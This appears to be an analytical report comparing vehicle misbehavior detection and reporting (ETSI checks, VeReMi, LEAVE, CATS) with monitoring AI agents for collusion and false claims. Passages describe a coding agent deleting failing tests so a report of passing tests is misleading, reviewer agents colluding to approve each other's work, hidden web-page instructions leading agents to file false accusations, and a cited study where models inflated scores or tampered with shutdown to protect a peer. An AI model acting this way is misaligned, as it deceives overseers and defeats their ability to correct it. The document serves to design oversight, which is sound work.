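If two agents share an operator, an exchange between them may be one company's internal business, even if it looks to outsiders like an agreement between independent bidders. Detecting this requires a registry that records who controls each agent, but a company could hide its control by registering agents through subsidiaries. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, tie permissions to the line of descent from an original agent. If an agent that may spend 100 units splits in two, its successors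 share the 100 units rather than receiving 100 each. Their system also doesn't count approvals from several certifiers under common control as independent. However, the prototype relies on a fixed list of who controls whom, so it does not address how a registry would find hidden owners.

Two agents with the same weights tend to make similar choices, even if they belong to competitors that have never been in contact, so similar behavior alone is weak evidence of an agreement. A certificate that names the model can reveal shared weights if the operator declared the model truthfully.

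Agents with identical weights can behave more or less alike depending on their instructions. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that agents with the same assigned persona gave more similar answers than agents with varied personas, and performed worse as a group. Shared instructions can also coordinate agents without any messages between them, as when an operator tells 50 agents never to bid below $90.

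### Ten certified agents with one model

Suppose ten companies each have a certified agent with its own key, and all ten agents run the same model. Each agent examines a supplier's offer and concludes that it is honest. The certificates show that there are ten agents and, if the registry verified them correctly, ten operators. But the more often the agents make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the offer is honest.

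A standard formula converts *n* agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 if the agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes together. Ten agents count as ten when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model on 50 forecasting questions. For ten agents, the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten honest agents running the same model was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

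Using different models helps less than one might hope, because the correlation between models was still 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found that they amounted to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Adding more judges would barely have helped, because at the correlation Kohli measured, the formula never exceeds 2.6 for any *n*.

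Better models may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Adding weaker, open-weight models to a panel of leading ones increased the equivalent number of independent judges, because the two groups made different mistakes.

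These numbers depend on the questions as well as the agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that answers from one model are correlated partly because some questions are harder than others. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Hossain and colleagues caution that an effective number of 3.5 doesn't mean three or four judges could replace a panel of ten.

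The formula applies to the agents' judgments. If the ten agents run one model and all judge the supplier honest, they should count as little more than one agent. But agents can also report what they observe. If the supplier gave each agent a different price, their ten signed records are ten pieces of evidence about what the supplier did, even though the agents share a model. If all ten read the same web page, they have one piece of evidence between them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that comparing the reports cannot distinguish these cases, because identical reports can come from independent observations and very different ones can be rewordings of a single observation. An auditor therefore needs to know where each agent got its information.

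### Privacy and accountability

The privacy case for unlinkable agents resembles the one for cars, but agents' messages can reveal much more. A person's agent may deal with a clinic, a bank and a possible new employer. If all three could tell it was the same agent, they could combine what they know into a profile that none of them has alone. Businesses also have reasons to want unlinkable agents. For example, a buyer that approaches ten suppliers under one name makes it easier for them to share information about it. Permanent names might even encourage collusion, because agents that recognize each other can return favors.

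An investigator who cannot link names may miss collusion. For example, two suppliers' agents might take turns submitting the lowest bid. If each uses a new name for every contract, the bidders will look unrelated in the record. Unlinkable names also make it easier for an owner to disown an agent, which Ramil and colleagues list as a threat to agent identity systems.

Conditional linkability is the obvious compromise, and the SCMS shows that authorities can divide the knowledge it requires. But the misbehavior authority starts from a suspicious message and then asks about its certificate. When bidders take turns, each bid looks normal, and the pattern appears only after someone links the bids. To find it, an auditor would have to link the messages of many innocent agents, which is the kind of leak Chen and colleagues found in the vehicle system.

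Using a different label in each market might reduce the damage. A registry could give each operator one label for all its bids in the pump market and an unrelated label in the steel market. An auditor could then see two operators taking turns in the pump market without learning who they are or what else they buy and sell. But the auditor would miss a coalition in which one operator gives way in the pump market in exchange for a reward in the steel market.

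## Telling a false message from a true one

Linking certificates is useful only once a message looks suspicious. Premise 3 is that a checker can see from the messages that something is wrong. This is often possible with cars, because a checker can compare a claimed position with the road. Many messages between agents have no such fact to check them against.

### Misbehavior includes honest faults

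ETSI defines misbehavior as sending false or misleading information, or information that local policy does not authorize, whether on purpose or not. A car with a faulty antenna misbehaves, and so does one whose owner invents a traffic jam. This makes sense on the road because a wrong position is equally dangerous in both cases, and a receiver usually can't tell a fault from a lie. The definition also covers wrong message types and messages sent too often. ETSI expects cars to check their own outgoing messages too, so a faulty car may detect the problem before any receiver does.

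In their survey, van der Heijden and colleagues contrast misbehavior detection, which classifies a message as correct if it reflects the real world, with ordinary intrusion detection, which sorts network traffic into benign and malicious. Checking for correctness fits collusion poorly, because collusion depends on what the agents are trying to achieve. A detector of incorrect messages would flag the supplier's agent that relied on an outdated stock list, but not two agents that coordinate their prices by telling each other the truth.

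### One false position and five kinds of check

ETSI sorts a receiver's checks into five classes by what the receiver compares the message with. Suppose Alice's car is driving east at 25 meters per second, and Bob's car is 30 meters behind it at the same speed. Alice's car broadcasts its true position. Half a second later, it broadcasts a position 100 meters farther east, although it has moved only 12.5 meters. Both messages give its speed as 25 meters per second.

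Bob's car can check a single message for implausible values (class 1). ETSI's documentation limits the plausible speed of a passenger car to 140 m/s, or 504 km/h, because the fastest car in the world stays below 500 km/h. The acceleration limit, 9 m/s², comes from the friction between rubber and asphalt. Both of Alice's messages pass because each one, taken alone, describes an ordinary car.

Comparing the second message with the first reveals the problem (class 2, conflict with the sender's earlier messages of the same type). Covering 100 meters in half a second requires a speed of 720 km/h, so Bob's car flags the message. A jump of 60 meters would still pass, even though it implies 432 km/h. ETSI also lists a stricter check, which compares the change in position with the stated speed. At that speed, Alice's car would move about 12.5 meters. Either check is harder if Alice's car changes its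 certificate between the two messages, because Bob's car must first work out that they came from the same sender.

The receiver's map and other knowledge of its surroundings may also help (class 3). If the road bends north after 80 meters, the claimed position could be inside a warehouse. On a straight road, the map wouldn't help. For warnings about events, a receiver can also use forecasts and statistics. ETSI gives the example of a traffic jam reported between midnight and 6 a.m., which is very unlikely on a normal road.

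Bob's car also has its own sensors (class 4). Its radar still shows a car 30 meters ahead, but the message puts Alice's car 117.5 meters ahead. This is probably the best evidence in the example, because Alice has no control over Bob's radar. However, this check depends on the assumption that the car in front sent the message and isn't an older car without a radio.

Finally, Bob's car can compare the message with those of other senders, or with other types of message from Alice's car (class 5). If a delivery truck in the warehouse is broadcasting the same position, at least one of the two vehicles is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Comparing message types would catch a car that warns of traffic slowed to 20 km/h and then gives its own speed as 50 km/h. ETSI's detector for this case flags a sender going more than twice as fast as the traffic it reported.

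A smaller lie is much harder to catch. If Alice's car always adds three meters to its true position, each message is plausible and consistent with the others. Whether anyone notices depends on how accurate the nearby sensors are and whether another car is in the claimed spot.

### Tests on simulated traffic

Researchers have few real attacks to study, so they simulate them. They usually report precision (P), the share of flagged messages that are false, and recall (R), the share of false messages that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low.

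Most early studies used their own unpublished simulations, which made detectors hard to compare. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) addressed this by releasing a public dataset of 225 simulation runs. Each run covers 100 seconds of traffic in Luxembourg, with between 35 and 519 vehicles, of which roughly 10, 20 or 30 percent are attackers. All the attackers in a run falsify their positions in one of five ways: they broadcast one fixed position, add a fixed offset to their true position, pick random points anywhere on the map, pick random points within 300 meters of their true position, or drive normally for a while and then pretend to have stopped. A check on whether the sender claimed to be within radio range and a simple check on speed caught different attacks, which suggests combining the two checks.

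An extended version of the VeReMi dataset has 19 types of attack, and 30 percent of its vehicles misbehave, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2024). The newest version, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks on the European position message, several driver profiles, and both city and highway traffic. It inserts the attacks into messages that have already been recorded, so researchers can add new ones without rerunning the simulation (*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, 2026).

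In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) used the extended dataset to test detectors when some of the data are missing, as when a building blocks the signal. They trained one detector by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and set a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm. They compared it with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The table gives the F1 scores with complete data and with 20 percent of the values missing at random.

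| False message | Reinforcement learning, complete | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| True position plus a fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| True values sent late | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

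With complete data, messages that were accurate but late were the hardest to detect. Sedar and Kalalas then let an attacker fill gaps in the data with values chosen to look ordinary. In tests with random speeds, this attacker evaded the reinforcement-learning detector in 58 to 78 percent of attempts, even though that detector had mostly better scores in the table. The attacker evaded XGBoost in at most 35 percent of attempts, and sometimes in fewer than 1 percent. The reinforcement-learning detector's overall accuracy stayed around 90 percent throughout, so a user who monitored only accuracy might not have noticed the evasions.

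Cars can also share what their sensors detect through collective perception messages, which list the objects around the sender, including cars that the receiver can't see. Tsukada, Arii and colleagues (2021), in *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations*, simulated traffic in which 10 percent of vehicles were attackers and falsified some of their positions by about 3 to 40 meters in the denser of two scenarios. Each receiver predicted where every known car would be next. If a message arrived under a new certificate, the receiver checked whether it fitted the predicted path of a known car, which would mean that the car had only changed certificates.

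In the denser traffic, receivers with a forward-facing sensor rejected 91 percent of the false messages but also 45 percent of the true ones. Many of the cars sending true messages came into view from behind buildings or trucks, so the receiver had no earlier track for them. With collective perception, receivers rejected 90 percent of the false messages and 31 percent of the true ones. Giving each car an all-round sensor instead made little difference, and receivers still rejected 44 percent of the true messages. Tsukada and colleagues point out that their method does not detect constant offsets, such as Alice's three meters, and that they did not test what happens if cars misreport what their sensors detect.

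Cameras at traffic lights are another independent source. In *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026) tested them against an attack designed to pass the usual checks. The attacker's car reports hard braking while it drives on, then gradually moves its reported position back to its true one, so that its track looks like normal driving. The simulation had 536 vehicles, 27 of them attackers, and cameras covered a 100-meter radius around up to 43 traffic lights. The system flagged a message if the cameras detected no vehicle within about two meters of the claimed position.

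The cameras produced no false alarms, so their precision was 1.0. With all 43 cameras in use, the median F1 score was 0.94, which implies they caught about 89 percent of the false messages. Checks based only on the messages had a median precision of just over 0.4 when a tenth of the cars took part, and about 0.23 when all of them did. More participating cars produced more overlapping reports and more false alarms.

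The cameras would do less well on real streets. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues note that satellite positioning can be off by one to five meters among tall buildings, so a two-meter tolerance would wrongly flag some cars there. The equipment is also expensive, especially for quiet rural roads. And since the system only checks whether some vehicle is at the claimed position, an attacker could pass the check by claiming the position of another real car. Catching this would require comparing the two cars' messages.

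### What the simulations leave out

The original VeReMi dataset and its extension are both simulated, as Boualouache and Engel (2022) note in *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond*. Large field datasets would be hard to collect because few production vehicles send regular position messages, according to *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026).

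The simulated attackers are also far more common than real ones are likely to be, which inflates precision. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of false messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones. If 30 percent of messages are false, 98 percent of its alarms are correct, but that falls to about 9 percent if only one message in a thousand is false. Monitoring agents for collusion will have the same problem if collusion is rare.

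The cars in VeReMi don't react to messages either, because the dataset is a recording. A false braking message never makes another car brake, and attackers can't adapt after a receiver rejects their messages. F2MD is a widely used framework that can run detectors during a simulation, but *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* observes that its evaluation covers detection and reporting, not how vehicles then move. The original VeReMi also can't show what happens when attackers combine different methods, and its attackers don't back up one another's false messages. Its results therefore provide little evidence about coalitions, even among cars.

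### Why the checks work for cars

To decide whether a message is false, a checker needs ground truth, a record of the facts that doesn't depend on the sender. In VeReMi this is a file containing every car's true position. No such file exists on the road, but physics and independent sensors provide a partial substitute. A car is in only one place at a time, two cars can't occupy the same spot, and friction limits how quickly a car can change speed. Bob's radar and the city's cameras also measure what Alice's car reports.

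The message format also helps. The speed field always contains a speed in fixed units, so a simple program can compare it with a limit. An agent might instead write, "Stock looks fine, so let's go ahead at the usual price." Before checking this, someone has to decide whether it asserts that somebody looked at the stock, that there is enough for this order, or only that the agent expects no trouble. A language model could interpret the sentence but would sometimes get it wrong. If it is the same model that the sender runs, it may also share the sender's mistakes, as the panels of judges did.

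Operators could make checking easier by requiring agents to put certain claims in fixed fields. A coding agent might have to give the version of the code it tested, the number of tests and the result. The agent could still write anything in the accompanying text.

### What could settle the truth of an agent's message

A checker can directly test some of the claims in agents' messages, for example by running a test, opening a file or asking the bank whether a payment cleared. These claims may be easier to check than those cars send, because a file either exists or doesn't, while a radar reading always has some error.

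The evidence has to come from a system that the sender can't alter. If a coding agent can edit the test log, the log is no better evidence than the agent's own message. The checker also needs access to the evidence. Whether a supplier has 400 pumps in its warehouse is a matter of fact, but the buyer's agent may have no way to find out except by asking the supplier's agent. An independent inspector or a shared inventory system could let the buyer check the claim.

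Checking an agent's claims can also take more work than checking a car's. A car's radar runs all the time, whereas repeating an agent's work to check it may take as long as doing it in the first place. A checker could examine a random tenth of the claims. An agent that made 20 false claims would have an 88 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), but an agent that lied once, about something important, would have only a 10 percent chance.

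Other messages can be checked only against what other agents say. Suppose the buyer's agent tells the supplier's agent that a competitor has offered the pumps for $85. If the competitor signed its offer, the buyer's agent can forward it, and the supplier's agent can use the signature to verify what the competitor wrote. If there is no signed copy and the competitor's agent denies making the offer, one of the two agents is wrong, but their messages don't show which. Agents that agree may also be wrong, because they may have the same source, run the same model or have arranged their answers. When two cars claim the same spot, a third car can look, but there may be no way to check the lowest price a supplier would accept unless the supplier opens its agent's instructions to an auditor.

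Requests, plans and offers are neither true nor false, although a request such as "Please approve this change" might still be a bad one. ETSI's definition still partly applies to them, because it includes information that the sender had no authority to send. For example, a program can check whether an agent may offer a price below $90 if the principal has written the limit down.

A checker can also compare an agent's stated plan with what it does next. Vehicle networks check warnings in a similar way, since a car that reports dangerous weather should be near it and should slow down. An agent that promises to bid $90 and then bids $95 has not kept its promise, though it may have had a good reason. But this check is of little use against collusion. If two bidders agree that one of them will bid high, the scheme works because both do what they said they would.

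### The five checks applied to a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all 212 of the project's tests passed. Each of ETSI's five classes has a counterpart:

| Compare the message with | Alice's car | The coding agent | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on plausible values | A speed above 504 km/h | 230 passes out of 212 tests | Ordinary text has few firm limits |
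| The sender's earlier messages | A jump of 100 meters in half a second | An earlier message gave the number of tests as 240 | Agents have good reasons to change what they say |
| Map or other local knowledge | A position inside a warehouse | The project's files contain 240 tests | The records may be wrong or closed to the checker |
| The receiver's own sensors | Radar shows the car elsewhere | The checker runs the tests and three fail | Cost, and access to the system |
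| Other senders or message types | A truck claims the same position | Another agent reports a failed test, or the tool log shows no test run | Other agents may share the error or belong to the coalition |

Limits on plausible values can also be used to check messages with fixed fields, such as orders and invoices, but most of these limits come from business rules rather than physics. A price of $900 for a $90 pump is suspicious, but a shortage could explain it.

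Comparing a message with earlier ones is a weaker check for agents than for cars. A car can't jump 100 meters between messages, but an agent can reverse its opinion of a piece of code between messages because it has read another file. A drop from 240 tests to 212 might mean that the agent deleted 28 failing tests, or that it removed duplicates as instructed. The checker would have to look at the deleted tests to find out. If the agent did delete failing tests, its statement that all the tests passed would be true but misleading.

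Local records and direct checks transfer best to other settings. They work for the coding agent because it produces files that another program can open and run. They would work less well for an agent that gives advice or negotiates, since much of its output is judgments and proposals.

Checking one agent's message against another's is unreliable when the two are colluding. If a coding agent and a reviewing agent have settled into approving each other's work, the reviewer will confirm whatever the coding agent reports. A tool log that neither agent can edit is better evidence than the reviewer's confirmation. The log could show, for instance, that the reviewer approved a change without opening any of the files. But this check would miss a reviewer that opened every file and approved the change anyway.

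## Reports, accusations and groups of lying insiders

When Alice's car appears to jump 100 meters in half a second, Bob's car can ignore the message. That protects Bob, but drivers farther along the road will receive Alice's next message without knowing about the jump. To protect them, Bob's car has to report the jump to somebody who can act on it. Premise 4 is that enough honest participants report what they see, with evidence that others can check.

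### One report, from car to authority

Bob's car first decides whether to file a report. ETSI doesn't expect a report for every suspicious message and leaves the decision to the equipment manufacturer. Each report needs signing hardware that has other work to do, storage that can fill up, and a connection that a moving car often lacks.

The report gives the message type, lists what the detectors found, and includes the evidence. Here, it would contain both of Alice's position messages and her certificate. Bob's car could add its radar reading, which contradicts the later message. The car must not send redundant reports about the same event.

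Bob's car signs the report with the key of its current pseudonym certificate, which must permit it to file misbehavior reports. The car then encrypts the signed report with the misbehavior authority's public key, so that a roadside unit that relays it can't see who is accusing whom. ETSI requires both steps, yet it also defines upload addresses for unencrypted reports and for unsigned ones. An unsigned report is little more than an anonymous tip, because nothing in it shows that an approved car sent it.

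The upload can wait until the car has a connection, such as a mobile network, the owner's home Wi-Fi, a charging station or a mechanic's diagnostic plug. The server confirms that it has received the report, and Bob's car doesn't wait for a decision.

In the US design, reports go through the registration authority, which mixes reports from many cars. Brecht and colleagues (2018) explain that this keeps the misbehavior authority from following a reporter's route from one report to the next. The report format was still unfinished when they wrote, but SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) has since specified one. ETSI's 2026 standard includes SAE's definitions for reports about basic safety messages.

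The authority must then determine what happened, how serious it was and which vehicle was at fault. It may need to ask other bodies whether two certificates belong to the same car. ETSI also describes optional checks on the reporter, since a car with a faulty radar may wrongly report many nearby cars.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter

ETSI requires a report to contain enough evidence for the authority to verify the observation itself. An earlier proposal, *Misbehavior Reporting Protocol for C-ITS* (Kamel, Ben Jemaa and colleagues, 2018), had a similar aim.

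Alice's two messages meet this requirement well. Anyone can check her signatures, measure the distance between the two positions and calculate that the car would have needed to travel at 720 km/h, so it doesn't matter whether Bob is honest. But the authority has only Bob's word for the radar reading. His signature on the report proves that his car sent the reading, but not that the radar produced it.

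What the authority can recheck depends on how the reporter noticed the problem:

| The message conflicts with | The report must enclose | What the authority can recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on plausible values | The message | The whole observation |
| The sender's earlier messages | At least two messages | The whole observation |
| Other senders or message types | At least two messages | The conflict, but not always who is wrong |
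| A map or other local knowledge | The message and, for some checks, the local data | The conflict, if the authority has a reliable map |
| The reporter's own sensors | The message and, for some checks, the sensor reading | The message, but not the reading |

A reporter could mislead an investigator even with signed messages, by selecting two that look contradictory and leaving out the ones that explain them. ETSI gives the example of a policy that requires a report to include five messages before and five after the suspicious one, which makes such omissions harder.

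A dishonest reporter can also create a conflict. If Mallory falsely broadcasts that she is at Alice's true position and then reports that two cars are in the same place, both messages in the report are authentic. The authority can confirm that they conflict, but it needs a camera or another car to find out which is false.

### The 2022 criticism of the European design

Yoshizawa and Preneel attacked the European reporting scheme in *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken*, presented at a standards conference in November 2022. ETSI published a version of its standard in January 2023 and the current version in January 2026.

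Preneel also co-wrote a broader review of European V2X security that year, *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems*, with Yoshizawa, Singelée and others. Three of the problems it raises affect reports, and the 2026 standard only partly resolves them.

ETSI earlier described implausible behavior too abstractly, so different manufacturers would detect different things. It now publishes a list of checks, with the condition that triggers each one and the evidence the report must contain. This is an improvement, although two cars that detect the same implausible behavior may still make different decisions about reporting it.

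Reports can also reach an authority that can't act on them. Suppose a car from one country has an accident in another that damages its sensors, and it begins to send false positions. Local cars report it to the local authorities, who can't revoke its certificates because they didn't issue them. The 2026 standard allows for several misbehavior authorities and for an intermediary that forwards each report to the right one, but it doesn't cover how a car finds their addresses. It also deals only with the route from the car to an authority, so cooperation between countries needs separate rules.

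Yoshizawa and colleagues also warned that when a decision depends on information from several cars, a small number of malicious or faulty ones can skew it. Requiring evidence helps when the evidence is Alice's own contradictory messages, but much less when five reporters claim that their radars show an empty road where Alice says she is. The standard does not tell the authority how to weigh those five reports. It also requires that the authority be unable to link a reporter's pseudonyms to its long-term identity, so the authority needs help from other bodies even to find out whether the reporters are five different cars.

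### Accusing an innocent car

Suppose Mallory wants to make the authority revoke Alice's certificates. She can't forge a message from Alice without Alice's key, but she can invent a radar reading as evidence against Alice.

An invented reading would count as misbehavior under ETSI's definition, so Mallory could lose her own certificates. *Lacan* (2026), a proposal for making users of anonymous networks accountable, describes such a penalty in detail. The recipient of a forbidden message reports it by sending a verifier the text, the encrypted original, the key and the sender's signature. If any of these fails a check, the verifier holds the recipient responsible.

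Penalizing false reports is reasonable when anyone can recheck them, because an honest reporter is unlikely to be penalized. Penalties are harder to justify for sensor readings. Errors from a dirty radar would look like deliberate lies, and car owners who expected penalties might switch reporting off.

*Lacan* also relies on witnesses. The verifier asks the relays that carried the message whether it passed through them, and blames the reporter unless a majority confirm it. A coalition that controlled most of the relays might be able to get an honest reporter blamed by denying that they carried the message.

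### Five reports and twenty names

Suppose an authority accepts radar readings as evidence and revokes a car's certificates once five other certificates have reported it. Mallory's car has 20 valid pseudonym certificates, so Mallory can file all five reports alone and could frame four cars without using any certificate twice.

The authority can prevent this by linking the reporters. In the US system, it can use linkage values to check whether two certificates belong to one car. Mallory's five reports then count as one, and Alice keeps her certificates. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe partial linking, in which investigators link only messages that would be suspicious if they came from the same sender, so the authority doesn't need to link everybody's messages.

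*Zero-Knowledge Proof of Distinct Identity* (2024) describes a way for cars to prove that their pseudonyms belong to different vehicles without revealing which ones. It assumes that nobody can extract a pseudonym's key from a car's hardware. An attacker who took keys from other people's cars would have identities that really were distinct, and the proposal does not try to prevent this.

Linking fails if Mallory has four friends with cars of their own:

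| Who reports Alice | Certificates | Cars after linking | Does the authority revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory, using five pseudonyms | 5 | 1 | No |
| Five honest drivers' cars | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Mallory and four friends | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| The same five, using 20 pseudonyms each | 100 | 5 | Yes |

The authority can correctly confirm that the reports come from five different cars with five owners, but this doesn't reveal that the owners have all agreed to lie. Checking that the cars were close to Alice wouldn't help much either, because they could drive past her together.

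A higher threshold would require a larger conspiracy, but it would also protect cars that are faulty. Suppose ten honest cars pass a faulty one, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of detecting and reporting the fault. The probability of at least two reports is 85 percent, but the probability of at least five is only 15 percent. On a quiet road, fewer than five honest cars may pass the faulty one.

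The number of reporters matters much less if the authority can check the evidence itself. One report containing Alice's two contradictory messages proves the jump as well as five would. An authority could therefore act on a single such report, and treat sensor readings only as a reason to look for independent evidence, such as traffic camera footage. It would catch fewer faulty cars, but five liars could no longer get an innocent car revoked by agreeing on a story.

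### Letting nearby cars vote

A faulty car can do damage while it is being investigated, so Raya and colleagues (2007) designed the LEAVE protocol (Local Eviction of Attackers by Voting Evaluators) to let nearby cars act sooner. A car whose detector flags a neighbor broadcasts an accusation. Other cars add up the accusations they receive, giving less weight to accusers that have themselves been accused. When the total passes a threshold, they ignore the accused car and warn others to do the same. The authority can decide later whether to revoke the car's credentials.

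LEAVE assumes that most cars around the accused are honest. This can be false on one stretch of road even if nearly all cars in the country are honest. If Mallory and four friends surround Alice's car and only two other cars are in range, the liars have five votes out of seven. Yoshizawa and colleagues point out that voting also needs enough cars to be present. ETSI notes that similar schemes, in which cars jointly confirm a traffic event, need many rounds of messages, which cause delays and don't fit the standard European protocol for event warnings.

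In *CATS*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) try to limit the damage from false votes by making votes scarce. Their system is for cars that share what their sensors detect. In their example of an attack, a car reports a nonexistent car running a red light, so that the victim brakes unnecessarily.

Each car compares the objects its neighbors report with what its own sensors detect. It votes for a neighbor if the data match, votes against it if they conflict, and abstains if it can't see the reported location. The car sends its vote to a central authority, along with a recent signed message from the neighbor as evidence that it was nearby. The authority knows which pseudonyms belong to which car, so a car with 20 pseudonyms still has only one vote.

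A car that votes against another temporarily loses the right to vote. The authority bans a car if it receives votes against that car in two separate periods, which were 20 seconds long in the tests. One car can't cast both votes, so a false ban requires two colluding cars. The suggested length of a first ban is seven days, and the accusers have to wait longer than that before they can vote again. Attackers would therefore need at least 200 cars of their own to keep 100 innocent cars banned continuously.

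Asavisanu and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with an average of more than 27,000 cars on the road at once. Up to 20 percent of the cars misbehaved. CATS let through about 230 times fewer false messages than the next best system, which relied on reputation alone, but it blocked about four times as many true ones. On average, it banned a misbehaving car in less than 58 seconds.

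These runs didn't test coordinated accusers. The cars with faulty sensors voted against everyone, but the deliberate attackers sent false data and voted honestly. In a separate simulation of voting alone, all the malicious cars worked together to ban as many honest cars as possible. Honest cars returned to service faster than the attackers could ban them, and the results were nearly the same whether 5 or 50 percent of the cars were malicious. This result required making cars wait longer if they repeatedly voted against others, because each new ban on a victim also lasts longer.

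The rule makes mass attacks difficult, but two cars that have saved their votes can still get a chosen victim banned whenever they like. The authority can't recheck the accusation, because the ballot contains the voter's reason but not the sensor data in dispute. Two votes can also make a car "untrusted" before any ban, and an untrusted car can't vote, so colluders could use their votes to silence a witness.

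The voting limit also applies to honest cars. If each of *n* neighbors has a probability *p* of still having a vote, the chance that at least one can vote against a faulty car is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Asavisanu and colleagues aimed for a 99 percent chance, which requires *p* to be at least 68 percent with four neighbors and 99 percent with one. The waiting period therefore can't be very long where traffic is light.

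CATS also has each car compare data from several trusted neighbors and reject the minority version. The calculations behind this method assume that errors are independent. If each of five neighbors has a 1 percent chance of sending false data, the probability that at least three do so is about one in 100,000. That estimate doesn't hold if three of the five collude, because they can outvote the other two whenever they choose.

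### Agents as witnesses

Agents could file reports much as cars do. Suppose one pump supplier's agent writes to a competitor's agent that it will keep its price above $90 this month if the competitor does the same. If the competitor's agent is honest, it can forward the message to an authority. If the message has a valid signature, the authority can recheck the evidence without a second witness.

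An honest agent can report a collusive message only if it receives one, and two colluding agents may write only to each other. Reports are therefore more likely to expose attempts at recruitment than established coalitions. A coalition member that changes sides could also report the others. Competition authorities encourage this in human cartels by reducing or waiving the fine for the first company to confess, and the principals of AI agents could be offered similar terms.

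The forwarded message may also be weak evidence. Neither A2A nor MCP requires agents to sign their messages, and a reporter could have written both sides of an unsigned conversation. Context also matters more than it does for cars, because the sentence about the $90 price might come from a training exercise or a joint venture that both companies approved. A rule like ETSI's, requiring reports to include several messages before and after the suspicious one, would help the authority judge the context, but it would also reveal more of both companies' business.

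Counting reports is even less reliable for agents. An operator can start five more agents in minutes, so an authority would have to count operators and find out which of them have the same owner. Even honest agents with different owners tend to make the same mistakes if they run the same model, so if five of them suspect a supplier, the authority can't treat their reports as five independent judgments.

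An outsider could also trigger false reports without owning any of the agents. If a web page contains hidden instructions to accuse a certain supplier, every agent that reads the page and complies will file a correctly signed report. The reporting agents would have separate owners, and none of them would have meant to lie.

The voting rule in CATS could discourage some of this if it applied to each operator, because an operator that had accused one competitor would have to wait before accusing another. But a company that needs to exclude only one rival, in the week when a large contract is up for bidding, would probably accept that restriction. An authority for agents should therefore be slower than CATS to exclude a participant on unsupported accusations, at least where a delay would do little harm.

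Premise 4 also requires agents to be willing to report. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* by giving models tools and staged evidence of misconduct, then recording whether they reported it to outsiders without being instructed to. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often if their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often if their task was complex or they had a detailed workflow. Much of the work companies give agents is complex and follows a set workflow, so an operator that wants reports should probably ask for them explicitly and provide a channel for them.

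In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) set up simulated workplaces in which a model learned that another model faced shutdown, for example because of a poor performance score. Some models inflated the score or tampered with the shutdown procedure, although nobody had told them to protect the other model. The frequency ranged from rarely to almost always, depending on the model and the scenario, and was higher when the two models had a history of cooperation. The scenarios were artificial, but they resemble the case of a reviewing agent that has worked with the same coding agent for months, so it would be risky for an operator to rely on that reviewer alone to report the coding agent's misconduct.

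### Reports in which every message is true

If two suppliers' agents truthfully tell each other their next prices, a report that includes their messages proves what the agents wrote, but the authority won't find an error in any of the messages.

Whoever checks a report needs to know which rule the agents broke. ETSI's definition of misbehavior also covers unauthorized information, even if it is true. In *Lacan*, the verifier checks whether a message violated the receiver's contract at the time. If both suppliers had instructed their agents in writing never to discuss future prices with competitors, a single signed message could prove a violation. The report would have to include the rule, or a reference to a dated copy that the agents couldn't alter.

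The authority also has to know who set the rule and who could waive it. If the suppliers wanted their agents to fix prices, the agents followed instructions and the buyer is the one harmed. The relevant standard would then be the buyer's rules for bidders, or competition law. An authority that checked only whether each agent had obeyed its supplier would clear both agents.

Some coordination breaks no rule in any single message. If two suppliers take turns submitting the lower bid on ten contracts, for example, only the whole series of bids looks suspicious, and the buyer may be the only honest party who has it.

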